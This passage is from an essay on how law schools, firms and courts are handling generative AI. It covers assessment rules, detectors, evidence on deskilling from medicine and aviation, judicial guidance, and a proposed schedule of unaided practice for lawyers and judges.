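In May 2026, UC Berkeley's law school adopted one of the strictest AI policies of any leading American law school. The policy took effect that summer and covers 1,120 students, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026).

The main rule, which LexBlog quotes, prohibits using AI for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating, or editing any work submitted for credit". Students may not ask a chatbot to suggest a thesis, summarise a legal rule for a paper, point out repetitive passages or correct the grammar. They also may not use AI for any purpose in an exam, or upload readings, slides or recordings to an AI system.

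Students can still use AI to prepare for class, tutor themselves and find sources for a paper, but a citation to a source that doesn't exist "will raise a presumption of prohibited AI use". Under the rule on uploads, a student may ask a chatbot to explain a point of property law but may not give it the lecturer's slides on the subject.

Any teacher can set different rules for a course, in writing and with notice, as long as students disclose the AI use the teacher allows. Chris Hoofnagle, a professor who helped write the policy, says in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026) that teachers don't need the dean's approval to opt out and don't have to justify doing so.

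Hoofnagle's main reason, which is close to Lord Sales's, is that people who can't analyse a case or build an argument won't recognise a good argument when an AI produces one. He also had a disciplinary reason. The school's earlier policy allowed AI for brainstorming and grammar, and students accused of plagiarism would answer that they had only corrected their grammar. He called that permission a "get out of jail free" card. Berkeley therefore seems to have banned grammar correction partly to make its other bans enforceable. Dyslexic students and those writing in a second language lose the most from the ban on grammar correction, and it is hard to see how help with punctuation would stop anyone learning to reason about law.

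LexBlog calls the exception for legal research backwards, because general-purpose chatbots are prone to inventing cases. It would rather allow research tools that link to real judgments. But a student can catch an invented case by looking it up, and Berkeley makes students responsible for doing so. A more serious objection is that students who get a list of cases from an AI, even a more accurate one, miss what Cline says lawyers learn by searching by hand. If Berkeley wants to protect judgement, finding sources is one of the first tasks it should keep free of AI, at least for first-years.

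LawNext's *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) argues that the classroom is the safest place to practise catching AI's mistakes, and that a three-year ban delays this practice until a missed mistake could harm a client. It suggests asking students to correct a deliberately flawed AI brief. Berkeley's ban is a default, so a teacher could opt out of it to set that exercise. Seth Chandler, a law professor at Houston, doesn't accept the opt-out as a defence of the ban, because he thinks students will fear the default and employers will judge the school by it.

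Hoofnagle himself describes policing AI as a "Sisyphean task". The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw, like ordinary search engines, now show AI summaries in response to standard searches, so students can get help from AI without asking for it.

### Rules that leave more room for AI

Columbia Law School, by contrast, teaches students about AI from the start, providing training at orientation and adding AI modules to some first-year courses. Its *AI Policy*, in force since August 2026, allows students to use AI to summarise cases, test arguments and tighten their prose, provided they disclose any use that contributes to the work. They may not use it in exams, to translate their own writing into English, or to do the legal analysis that an assignment is meant to assess.

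Columbia's rule is more lenient than Berkeley's but harder to enforce. A Berkeley teacher only has to show that a student used AI on a paper, while a Columbia teacher has to work out whether the student or the AI did the reasoning. University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Policy on Generative AI* (2023) bars students from taking anything from AI that it would be plagiarism to take from a person without credit. Students may therefore use AI to brainstorm and proofread, but not to compose a paragraph, even if they disclose it in a footnote.

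A school can also require AI training while keeping AI out of its exams. In 2025, Case Western Reserve University in Ohio began requiring first-year law students to earn a certificate in legal AI. Its final exams are in person by default and allow no internet access, according to ABA Journal's *Some law profs move to old-school assessment methods to combat AI*.

The National University of Singapore has come closest to Lord Sales's "protected parts". *Strengthening Foundational Skills in the AI Era* (Poh, 2026) reports that from August 2026 its first-year students can't use legal AI tools such as Harvey, and that they get Harvey's case summaries only from the second year. The rule covers how students read as well as what they hand in. It fits the evidence that AI helps people more once they can read a case without it. But the university can't stop students from using free chatbots to summarise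 the same cases.

### How British law schools divide the marks

University College London (UCL) has gone furthest among the British schools with published figures. Legal Futures' *Law school sets minimum "secure" assessments to combat GenAI* reports that between 50% and 100% of the assessment in every taught module must be "secure", meaning that AI can't substitute for the skill being tested. In-person written exams and oral assessments count as secure. In the remaining coursework, students may not use AI to create or alter content unless the module's teacher allows it. UCL's academics reject the argument that students should have the tools they will have at work. They say the university is marking the skill behind a brief, even though the brief may look like one written in a firm.

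Warwick is moving 12 optional modules and two first-year modules to in-person exams in 2026/27, according to *DUG update*, an email to students (O'Brien, 2026). The London School of Economics (LSE) requires some "observed" assessment in every programme and puts current practice across universities at 25% to 60% in *Staff FAQs on the use of GenAI in teaching, learning and assessment*. To protect the value of the degree, LSE's law school now also lets teachers return to closed-book exams.

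Birmingham Law School has mostly reduced the weight of written exams. Its *Law assessment changes* shows them falling from 70% to 58% of first-year marks on its main law degree and from 78% to 22% in the second year, but rising from 25% to 30% in the third. The school says it wanted a wider range of assessments. Some of what it calls coursework may be supervised, so these figures don't show exactly how many marks a student could earn with AI.

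The weight given to supervised exams matters a good deal. Suppose a student gets 75 for coursework that an AI wrote and 45 in a supervised exam. If each counts for half, the average is 60, just enough for an upper second-class mark. It would be 68 under Birmingham's new second-year weights and about 52 under the old ones. A law firm could not tell from the transcript that this student can barely pass without AI. Universities could report the supervised mark separately, which would cost almost nothing and help firms looking for lawyers who can later supervise AI.

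### What the professional exams leave out

The SQE takes place under supervision, so it already checks what candidates can do without AI. SQE1 has 360 multiple-choice questions. SQE2 has four oral exercises and 12 written ones, none longer than an hour. The drafting exercise lasts 45 minutes. In the research exercise, candidates get a bundle of sources, some of them irrelevant, and write a note. They have to pick out the right authorities, but they don't have to search a database of several hundred thousand cases or decide when they have looked far enough.

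The Bar Standards Board sets central exams in civil and criminal litigation for aspiring barristers, while course providers test advocacy, client conferences, opinion writing and drafting. An opinion-writing exam may last several hours, which is closer to real work. But neither branch of the profession examines candidates on a two-day search, a chronology built from 3,000 emails, or a draft rewritten after detailed criticism.

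Most of Lord Sales's examples are long tasks like these. Universities have traditionally tested them through dissertations and research papers, which students write unsupervised over several weeks. *Generative AI in Legal Education*, which describes a two-year classroom experiment, suggests dropping long-form writing such as master's theses. That would end the cheating, but it would also remove one of the few occasions when a student has to work on one legal problem for a month.

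### Supervised writing

An in-person, invigilated exam is the most reliable way to find out what someone can write alone. In *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, gives an example from an economics course at Brown University. Roberto Serrano set a take-home midterm for the course in spring 2026, and enrolment nearly tripled. The average mark was 96%, up from between 65% and 80% in the past, even though he had made the paper harder than usual. He then held the final exam in person. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine more didn't turn up, and the average was 48.6%. The two exams covered different material, and the take-home format may have attracted weaker students, but neither seems likely to explain most of the gap.

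Supervised writing works badly when it rewards typing speed. Sag cites a study in which law students typed between 21 and 108 words a minute. In a three-hour exam, a 3,000-word answer would take the slowest typist 143 minutes and the fastest 28, leaving them 37 and 152 minutes to think. A 1,500-word limit would leave them 109 and 166 minutes, cutting the fastest typist's advantage by about half.

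A word limit also makes extra time for disabled students fairer. A third of Sag's property class had extra time, usually 50% more. One student with double time told him that he would have written 6,000 words without a limit, mostly by copying in his notes. Sag, who is dyslexic and has ADHD, thinks extra time overcorrects when an exam gives marks for every correct statement. When answers must be short, extra time still helps students who need it but gives little advantage to those who don't.

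Sag also wants closed-book exams, which is more debatable. An LSE student quoted by Slatcher and Santaniello in *Case Closed (Book)* described open-book exams as an informal but crucial help for people with mental health problems or learning difficulties. Another said they had switched from forming views to memorising principles. A school that only wants to stop students using AI during the exam doesn't need to ban printed notes, even though AI may have written them.

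British universities have a legal duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, but no equivalent duty towards students who write in a second language. These students may know the law well and still need longer to write about it in English. A word limit helps them too, as does marking the reasoning separately from the prose.

### Questions about submitted work

Oral questioning can assess work that is too long for an exam room. About a week before the exam, Wayne Unger of Quinnipiac University sends students a problem. He then questions each of them for 20 minutes and gives 10 minutes of feedback. The exam counts for half the grade. Students may prepare with AI, but Unger expects his follow-up questions to expose anyone who can't take the analysis further.

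Unger would need 100 hours to do this for a class of 200, so he does it only in his smaller classes. The University of Warwick's *DUG update* (2026) describes a less time-consuming version, in which students declare how they used AI and the school may call them to a viva, an oral exam, to show that the work is theirs. A school could pick one student in ten at random for each piece of coursework. That would take ten hours per piece for a class of 200, and a student who cheats on eight pieces would have a 57% chance of being questioned on at least one of them. Random selection is also fairer than picking students whose work looks suspicious, since a teacher may be suspicious simply because a quiet student, or one who makes mistakes in spoken English, has written well.

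A viva can't prove who wrote the paper, because a student who had AI write it and then spent two days mastering it might do very well. That student has learned some law but hasn't practised writing from scratch. Vivas are also harder for people who stammer, have severe anxiety, need time to process a spoken question or are answering in a second language. Examiners can reduce this problem by providing the questions in writing a few minutes beforehand. Unger marks persuasiveness and thinking on one's feet, which makes sense for future advocates but may penalise people who would check documents carefully and reliably.

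### Draft histories

Word processors can record how a document changes over time, so a teacher can ask a student about a long, polished passage that was pasted in all at once. Warwick is introducing compulsory method statements with some coursework, and Case Western encourages teachers to set writing in stages so that they can watch it develop.

As proof, a draft history is weak. A student can retype an AI's answer by hand, with pauses, and an AI agent can do the typing too. Innocent people can also leave odd histories. Someone who dictates because of a disability may produce long blocks of text at once, and someone who drafts in Polish and then translates will paste in whole pages. (Berkeley and Columbia would punish the Polish speaker for using AI to translate, though perhaps not for translating unaided.)

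Draft histories are more useful for teaching. A teacher who reads an early draft and asks whether a partition is part of the building improves the student's reasoning, whether or not the student cheated. Reading drafts takes staff time, as does investigating misconduct.

### Locked-down computers

Lockdown software stops a laptop from opening anything except the exam. Oxford uses it for its postgraduate law exams, which students take in person on their own laptops. Practical problems such as the number of sockets, unstable internet and invigilation had limited which rooms the university could use, according to the University of Oxford's *Examiners' Report BCL MJur 2024-25* (2026).

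Lockdown software controls the laptop but not the phone in a student's pocket, so somebody still has to watch. Sag says students have told him of others boasting about using AI in the private rooms that some disabled students get. He admits this is hearsay. An invigilator in each room would prevent any such cheating, but schools would have to pay for the extra staff. The software can also block the screen readers and dictation programs that some disabled students depend on, so a school has to test each student's equipment before the exam.

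Locked-down computers could fill the gap that the professional exams leave. A law school could give students two days in a supervised room to write a full research memo, using a legal database with its AI features switched off. With one invigilator for every 40 students, a class of 200 would need about 70 hours of supervision, less than the 100 hours of questioning that Unger's method would take. Students could consult AI overnight but bring back only what they remembered. The main obstacle is that Lexis or Westlaw would have to supply a version without AI.

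### AI detectors

Detectors estimate from a text's wording whether an AI wrote it. They are cheap, but the early ones were inaccurate. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, six months after releasing it. By the company's figures, it had flagged 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. In a class of 200 where 40 students had used AI, it would have flagged about ten of them and about 14 students who had not.

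Students writing in a second language fared far worse. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays from an English-language test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. They treated plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write that way.

Sag says he would rather toss a coin than use a detector on a single piece of work. He probably underrates the newest detectors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that, on longer passages, the best commercial detector rarely flagged human writing or missed AI writing. But even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest work, an honest student who submits 20 pieces over a degree has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.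 Detectors also check only wording, so they may find nothing if a student gets a thesis and an outline from AI and then writes the paper personally. Berkeley bans both uses, and these are the steps where the student most needs to think.

A detector's result might reasonably prompt a conversation about the work. It shouldn't decide a misconduct case.

### Why law firms find it harder

Law firms have publicised far more training with AI than without it. Sidley Austin's London trainees must now spend one of their six placements in the firm's AI Knowledge Lab, after at least two in ordinary practice groups, Legal Cheek reports. Shoosmiths offered its lawyers a £1 million bonus pot for entering a million prompts into Microsoft's Copilot, according to *UCL law school takes on ‘AI slop’ with assessment overhaul* (Simpson, 2025). Kennedys is running a training programme with Spellbook, a legal AI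 company, in response to the threat to junior drafting work, the Law Gazette reports. No firm appears to have announced an AI-free placement for trainees or published results from one.

Some firms have banned AI for other reasons. Gupta (2026), in *AI risks hollowing out the law firm apprenticeship model*, recalls interning at a Toronto firm where a sign in the lift prohibited AI on client matters. Gupta justifies the ban by citing the duties of competence and confidentiality. The example shows that a firm can impose such a rule on everyone, but not whether its juniors learned more.

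In some ways a firm is better placed than a university to enforce AI-free work. It owns the computers, can switch off a trainee's AI account for six months, and can check the logs. A trainee who evades this by pasting a client's papers into a personal chatbot risks breaching confidentiality, which could end their career.

A firm lacks a reason to enforce the rule on a busy day. Clients expect AI to make the work cheaper. If the other side wants comments on a contract by six o'clock, a partner who can get an AI draft in ten minutes won't wait for the trainee's. The trainee also wants to look fast, because they hope for a job at the end of the two years. If the AI's draft is better, the firm can hardly give the client the worse one for the sake of the trainee's education.

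AI-free work in firms will therefore probably have to happen away from live deadlines. Firms could use their thousands of closed files. A partner could take the papers from a finished case, remove the advice and give a trainee two days to write their own on a computer with no AI. No client would be waiting, and the partner would already know where the difficulties were. Closed files could also ease a concern reported in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), where Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at Houston, fears that automation will leave juniors with "no real material" to train on.

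One such exercise a month would take a trainee about 180 hours a year, which fits within the 300 hours that clients stopped paying for in the earlier example. If a partner spends two hours on each memo and could have billed £500 an hour, the firm gives up £12,000 a year for each trainee, or £72,000 for a cadre of six. The trainee can't ring the client to ask how the partitions were fixed, so the partner would also have to play the client, and make time for the exercise every month even when paying work was waiting.

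## How qualified lawyers and judges keep their skills

Lawyers who learned to work without AI may still lose the ability if they use AI every day for ten years. Lord Sales feared this would happen to judges, whose "critical faculties will atrophy" (quoted by Hilborne). Better training for beginners wouldn't prevent that. The risk depends on how quickly an experienced person's skill fades and how much practice maintains it, and nobody appears to have measured either in judges.

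The closest evidence from law goes against Lord Sales's fear that lawyers will lose their skills by using AI. In Autor and colleagues' study of patent lawyers, senior lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant. But the study covered only a short period and one kind of drafting. There is more evidence on doctors, and aviation regulators have worried about the same problem in pilots for decades.

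### Doctors who use AI for some patients

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that draws a box on the screen around possible growths. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that doctors working without AI found adenomas less often after four Polish centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures. The study covered only unaided examinations by 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found one in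 145 of 648 (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. For example, patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but three months on each side is too short to rule out a seasonal pattern or an existing trend.

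Three months would also be a very short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have changed their habits. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less far when the software was on. A doctor who expects a box to appear may search less actively, and may continue to do so with the next patient when the software is off.

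Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found any growth of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, while using AI for other patients | Unaided, after AI was gone |
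|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither group of Norwegian doctors got worse after AI was removed. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement almost disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination, because the three with the lowest starting rates did very few examinations in the last phase. Of the six experienced doctors, three finished with a higher rate than they started with and three with a lower one.

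Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Judges will be in the Polish doctors' position, because no court is likely to take AI away for a year, so a judge will write the occasional unaided judgment among many written with help.

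The Norwegian trial is also weaker evidence against deskilling than its size suggests. AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may have largely ignored it and never come to depend on it. By a rough calculation from its margin of error, the trial could also have missed a fall of about five points among these doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates held up over three years after AI arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept getting better, and the weaker ones did not. Since doctors tend to improve with experience anyway, AI might still have slowed them down. (A small Polish study of six doctors by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reports better later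 results after training with AI, but that concerns learning the skill, not keeping it.)

This evidence doesn't show whether experienced people get worse at unaided work while they use AI. If they do, the decline could happen within months, and a court that checked its judges only every five years would notice it far too late.

### How pilots practise flying by hand

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, advises in *Flightpath Management* (2022) that every pilot on the flight deck should be "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand. That includes the pilot who is only monitoring, because they must be ready to step in. The FAA wants airlines to find suitable times for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary passenger flights, so they don't practise only in simulators.

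Pilots can practise flying by hand for part of a flight or all of it. The FAA encourages them to hand-fly entire departures and arrivals from time to time, and potentially whole flights, according to extracts from its advice that bLizZuE posted on a pilots' forum in *AC 120-123*. It also suggests varying which automated systems they use. A pilot might switch off the autopilot but leave the automatic throttle on, then on another day switch off both, along with the on-screen guidance.

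EASA, the European regulator, gives similar advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). According to a flying school's summary, Swan Fly's identically titled *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), airlines should consider workload, weather and the complexity of the airspace when they decide where pilots can practise, and use recorded flight data to monitor the effects. Neither regulator's advice is binding, and the binding minimum is much lower. Airline pilots in America and Europe generally need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in a simulator.

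The evidence for this comes mainly from accidents and flight records. The FAA's advice goes back to a 1996 report that found weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aircraft was doing. A working group of regulators, airlines and researchers updated it in 2013. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* covers an FAA safety alert that cited "an increase in manual handling errors" in flight data. Flying's *FAA* describes a later alert, which the regulator issued because pilots losing control of the aircraft remained the leading cause of deaths in the industry.

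None of this proves that automation caused the errors, establishes how much manual flying is enough, or shows that aircraft would be safer with less automation. *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from RASG-PA, a regional aviation group for the Americas, attributes a fall in the rate of fatal accidents to new cockpit technology, but warns that dependence on it may reduce manual skill. Regulators have accepted both points, so pilots still use the autopilot but also practise for when it fails.

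### What carries over to law

Lawyers and judges could vary their practice as pilots do. A judge might use AI to find authorities one month but write the judgment alone, then do the research alone the next month and use AI to check the grammar. Occasionally, the judge would do a whole case without AI. Pilots prefer to practise in quiet conditions, and lawyers and judges could similarly choose a case with no urgent deadline.

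Practising without AI on real cases should be easier to justify than practising manual flying on real flights. Until about 2023, judges in England and Wales wrote every judgment without generative AI. A litigant whose judgment is written that way in 2027 may wait a little longer for it, but the method is not experimental.

Judges get less reliable feedback on their mistakes than pilots and doctors do. A pilot who drifts off course can see it on the instruments within seconds, and the flight recorder stores the data. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma may not find out for years, but the hospital can measure detection rates every month. A judge's mistake comes to light only if the losing party notices it, can afford to appeal, gets permission and then persuades the appeal court. Appeal courts are also reluctant to change a judge's findings of fact, because the judge heard the witnesses.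 A judge whose reasoning has declined could therefore go for years without being overturned.

On its own, unaided practice therefore helps a judge less than it helps a pilot. Someone also has to read what the judge wrote and point out what is missing, as a partner does for a trainee.

Another difference is that a pilot on autopilot still has the instruments and the view from the window, while a judge who reads only an AI's summary of the evidence sees just what the AI selected and has nothing to compare it with.

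### What judges may use AI for

The judiciary's guidance of 31 October 2025, which EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces in full, addresses that last danger. It requires judges always to read the underlying documents and makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling emails as potentially useful tasks for AI. It doesn't recommend using AI for legal research that the judge can't verify independently, or for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That judgement is out of date for the models of late 2026, so AI's inaccuracy is becoming a poor reason for judges to do their own analysis, and keeping the skill is a better one.

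The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, complements this guidance and directs the senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt. Its main limits, according to Scottish Legal News, are that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and, in the words Rose quotes, "remains fully accountable".

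Judges have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices since April 2025, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025). Under the position statement, they may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no access to the web. The judiciary has also run pilots in which AI transcribed and summarised material, redacted and analysed documents, and built chronologies. Some of these tasks need no legal skill, but building a chronology does, because it is how a lawyer notices gaps in the evidence, such as a month with no emails.

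Scottish Legal News reported in June 2026 that the Ministry of Justice would test AI assistants for Crown Court judges, to analyse case material, carry out legal research and identify cases ready for trial. Legal research is one of the two tasks for which the judiciary's own guidance does not recommend using AI.

These rules do more to protect responsibility than to protect skill. A judge who read every document and decided who should win could arguably comply while having AI find the authorities and draft the reasons, as long as the judge checked them all carefully. After five years, that judge would have written almost nothing. In his speech *AI and Civil Justice* (2026), Lord Briggs, a serving Supreme Court justice, asked how well judges would develop or even maintain their skills if they mostly reviewed drafts instead of starting them.

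Judges don't generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so outsiders can't tell how commonly they use AI. A tax tribunal judge, whose decision Lord Briggs cites, volunteered in 2025 that he had used it. English courts could usefully borrow a rule from Brazil, where judges may choose whether to mention AI in the written decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically. Such a record would show which judges had stopped working without AI.

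### Sharp's warning about independence

Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave judgment in *Ayinde*, wants judges to be able to think without AI for a different reason. In *Without Fear or Favour* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), a lecture of 22 June, she said that judicial independence requires freedom from "hidden dependencies" as well as from direct pressure. She distinguished assistance from influence, and was less worried about a crude mistake than about an "attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis".

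Suppose an AI lists the issues in the dispute over the late machine and leaves out whether the buyer caused the delay. The judge may decide every listed issue correctly and never think of the missing one. The judge would do better to list the issues before asking the AI, like a supervisor who works out a rough answer first.

Sharp also described "system capture", in which courts come to depend on a few commercial systems that they can't inspect and that suppliers update from outside. She expected this to happen gradually, through standard prompts, then standard summaries and risk scores, and eventually standard decisions. Judges who can still do the work without AI can notice when the summaries change, and a court made up of such judges can refuse to renew the supplier's contract. This reason for keeping up the skill would apply even if AI became more accurate than judges, because a supplier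 would still own the system.

She thought it would be irresponsible for an overstretched system not to use AI. The Crown Court had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. But she worried that officials would buy and evaluate the tools mainly for efficiency. The backlog also makes it hard to protect time for practice without AI, because using time that way delays cases.

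### What judges need in order to review AI's decisions

How much skill judges need also depends on whether AI starts deciding cases. Considering the right to a fair trial under article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Lord Sales suggested two ways this might happen. Parties might agree to let AI decide a particular class of dispute, since case law already allows people to waive that right voluntarily if they know what they are giving up. Or AI might decide first and a human court review the result, in fields such as planning, regulation and welfare. He considered serious criminal cases "a very different matter".

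If the parties consent and give up any appeal, no judge reviews the AI's decision. Judges would still have to rule on whether the consent was real, for example when a tenant ticked a box on page nine of a tenancy agreement, but they could do so without knowing how the AI reached its answer. The question may come up often if, as Vos (2026) predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, acceptance rapidly becomes automatic once people realise how much quicker and cheaper a machine is.

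In the model with human review, the skills a judge needs depend on what the review covers. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a review that was largely limited to points of law. It did not accept the review in *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), where a board that included local councillors had refused backdated housing benefit because it didn't believe the claimant's reasons for claiming late, and the reviewing court could not rehear the evidence. If courts treated AI in the same way, a judge reviewing a planning decision would mainly need to know planning law, while a judge reviewing a benefits decision that depended on somebody's honesty would need all the skills of a first-instance judge, including questioning witnesses and finding facts.

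Even a narrower review may require more experience than it seems to. Vos cites a group of French academics who want courts to consider using AI to assess personal injury compensation, because setting an award largely means comparing it with earlier ones. A judge who has assessed 200 injuries may sense that £9,000 is too little for a shoulder injury that ended a plasterer's career. But if the AI's awards have been slightly too low for ten years, they will look right to a judge who has only reviewed them, because that judge learned from them what a normal award is.

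Vos himself expects humans to keep deciding final appeals about basic rights, and draft Council of Europe guidelines would guarantee everyone access to a human judge. Judges would then decide the hardest cases without the practice they used to get from easier ones.

### Where new judges would learn

Judges can sit part-time for years before a full-time appointment. According to *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026), Dame Victoria Sharp became a Recorder, a part-time judge, in 1998, a deputy High Court judge in 2008 and a full High Court judge in 2009. This gave her 11 years to make her early mistakes as a judge while still practising as a lawyer.

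Lord Briggs guesses that people would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle but not one that threatened their liberty, their home or their access to their children. New judges could still learn on the cases left to humans, but they would be starting with serious matters such as evictions instead of minor disputes.

It might be better to keep some small claims for human judges. Suppose AI decides 10,000 small claims a year in one region, and the court sends 5% of them, chosen at random, to new part-time judges. At four hearings a day, those 500 claims would fill 125 days, enough for eight judges to sit for 15 days each. The court could also have AI decide the same claims without releasing its results, then compare its decisions with the judges'. This would give new judges feedback that beginners have never had and let the court check the AI continually.

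The people in those 500 cases would wait longer, partly for the benefit of future litigants. Patients accept something similar when a trainee surgeon operates under supervision. The court could let claimants who objected have the AI's decision instead, as long as few enough did so that the remaining cases were still typical.

### A practice schedule

No study shows how much work lawyers must do without AI to keep their judgement intact. The amounts below are a starting guess, based on the assumptions that skill could decline within about three months, as it may have done in Poland, and that lawyers should practise whole tasks as well as parts of them.

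| Work to do without AI | Solicitor who supervises AI | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| List the issues and note a likely answer before seeing the AI's | Every matter, for the points that decide it | Every contested case |
| Read the key documents and authorities in full | Every matter | Every case |
| Research and write from start to finish | One piece of advice every three months | One written judgment a month |
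| Build a chronology from the original documents | Twice a year | Twice a year |

The work in the first two rows is part of doing the job properly. The work in the other two takes extra time. If AI would have saved a solicitor a day on each task, the solicitor loses six days a year. If it would have saved a judge half a day, the judge loses seven. A firm could treat these days like the training it already pays for, and shouldn't charge the client for the extra hours. A court would have to shorten the judge's case list to match, or the practice will stop in the first busy month.

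Someone else should read each piece of unaided work produced under the last two rows. In a firm, the reader could be another partner. A judge's colleague should read the judgment only after the parties have received it, so that the reader cannot influence the decision. Retired judges could do much of this reading. The comments should be confidential and should not go to the Ministry of Justice. If officials could use them to rank judges, the exercise would become the kind of performance measure that Sharp warned about.

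Courts have one advantage over the Polish hospitals because judges' old work still exists. A reader who doesn't know the dates could compare a judge's unaided judgments from 2027 with some of the same judge's from 2022, which would provide a baseline from before AI. Firms can do the same with old advice if they remove client names and anything else that reveals the year.

Two warning signs should prompt an individual lawyer or judge to practise more. One is that the reader finds, in two out of three consecutive pieces, a missing authority or fact that would have changed the answer. The other is that the person keeps abandoning the view they noted before seeing the AI's answer, including when the AI later turns out to be wrong, which means they have stopped checking it. In either case, they could do twice as much unaided work for six months, or work without AI for a month. A month off is a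 plausible remedy because the Norwegian doctors performed normally once AI had gone, but their skills hadn't declined, so their results don't show that a break restores a lost skill.

For a group, the sign to look for is a fall of about a fifth in the share of unaided pieces that satisfy the reader, which matches the Polish decline in relative terms. Such a fall would be hard to see in one person's work, since a judge who goes from ten good judgments in 12 to eight may just have had harder cases. With detection rates like the Polish ones, researchers need roughly 820 examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting it. If legal work is similarly variable, 70 judges writing one unaided judgment a month would produce enough in a year. A firm with 30 supervisors would produce only 120 pieces, so it would have to rely on the signs for individuals or pool its results with other firms.

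The schedule should also allow courts and firms to reduce the amount of unaided work. In *Advanced Qualification Program* (FAA, 2017), the American aviation regulator lets airlines replace fixed training hours with training based on the skills their crews demonstrate. A court or firm that finds no decline in skills after two years could halve the unaided work and continue to review what remains.

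## How to test whether a lawyer can supervise AI

A firm could follow that practice schedule for years without learning whether its lawyers catch AI's mistakes. To find out, someone has to give the lawyers AI work that contains known mistakes and count how many they find. Neither of the main legal regulators in England and Wales requires such a test.

### What the regulators ask for

In *Competence in an AI world* (2026), a guest post for Legal Futures, Peter Fields and Michaela Hardwick argue that neither the SRA nor the Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers, offers a practical way to assess whether a lawyer's oversight of AI works. The regulators' documents support their claim.

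The SRA's *Statement of solicitor competence* already covers much of what a supervisor needs. Under section A5, solicitors should recognise "inconsistencies and gaps in information" and evaluate how good and reliable the information is. They should also judge their own strengths and limitations accurately (A2) and supervise other people's work effectively (C3). The statement doesn't mention AI, but a missing legal authority is a gap under A5 whether a person or an AI left it out.

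The difficulty is deciding how good a solicitor has to be at supervising AI. The SRA's *Threshold standard for competencies* describes five levels of performance, and new solicitors must reach the third. At that level they routinely achieve an "acceptable standard" on straightforward tasks, but their work on complex ones "may lack refinement". That description could fit a solicitor who misses anywhere from one AI error in 20 to one in four.

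After qualifying, solicitors declare each year that they have reflected on their practice and dealt with their learning needs. The SRA's *Annual assessment of continuing competence 2026* (2026) reports that 606 solicitors said in 2025 that they had not met the requirements. The SRA accepted most of their reasons, such as illness or maternity leave. It also reviewed 123 training records from criminal and civil lawyers, but "did not assess the quality or effectiveness" of the training. The annual declarations are unlikely to reveal never-skilling, because lawyers may not notice it in themselves.

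The BSB's *Professional Statement for Barristers* (2016) sets out what barristers should be able to do on "day one" of practice. Fields and Hardwick point to competences 2.5 and 2.6, which require barristers to reflect on their work and keep developing their skills. Under the BSB's more specific *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026), in force since 18 May, barristers who use AI for legal analysis should know how to "methodically evaluate the quality and reliability" of its output. They should also verify it independently and not assume that the AI has considered everything relevant. The guidance also recommends audit logs, which can show what a barrister asked and what the AI answered, but not whether the barrister would have noticed a wrong answer.

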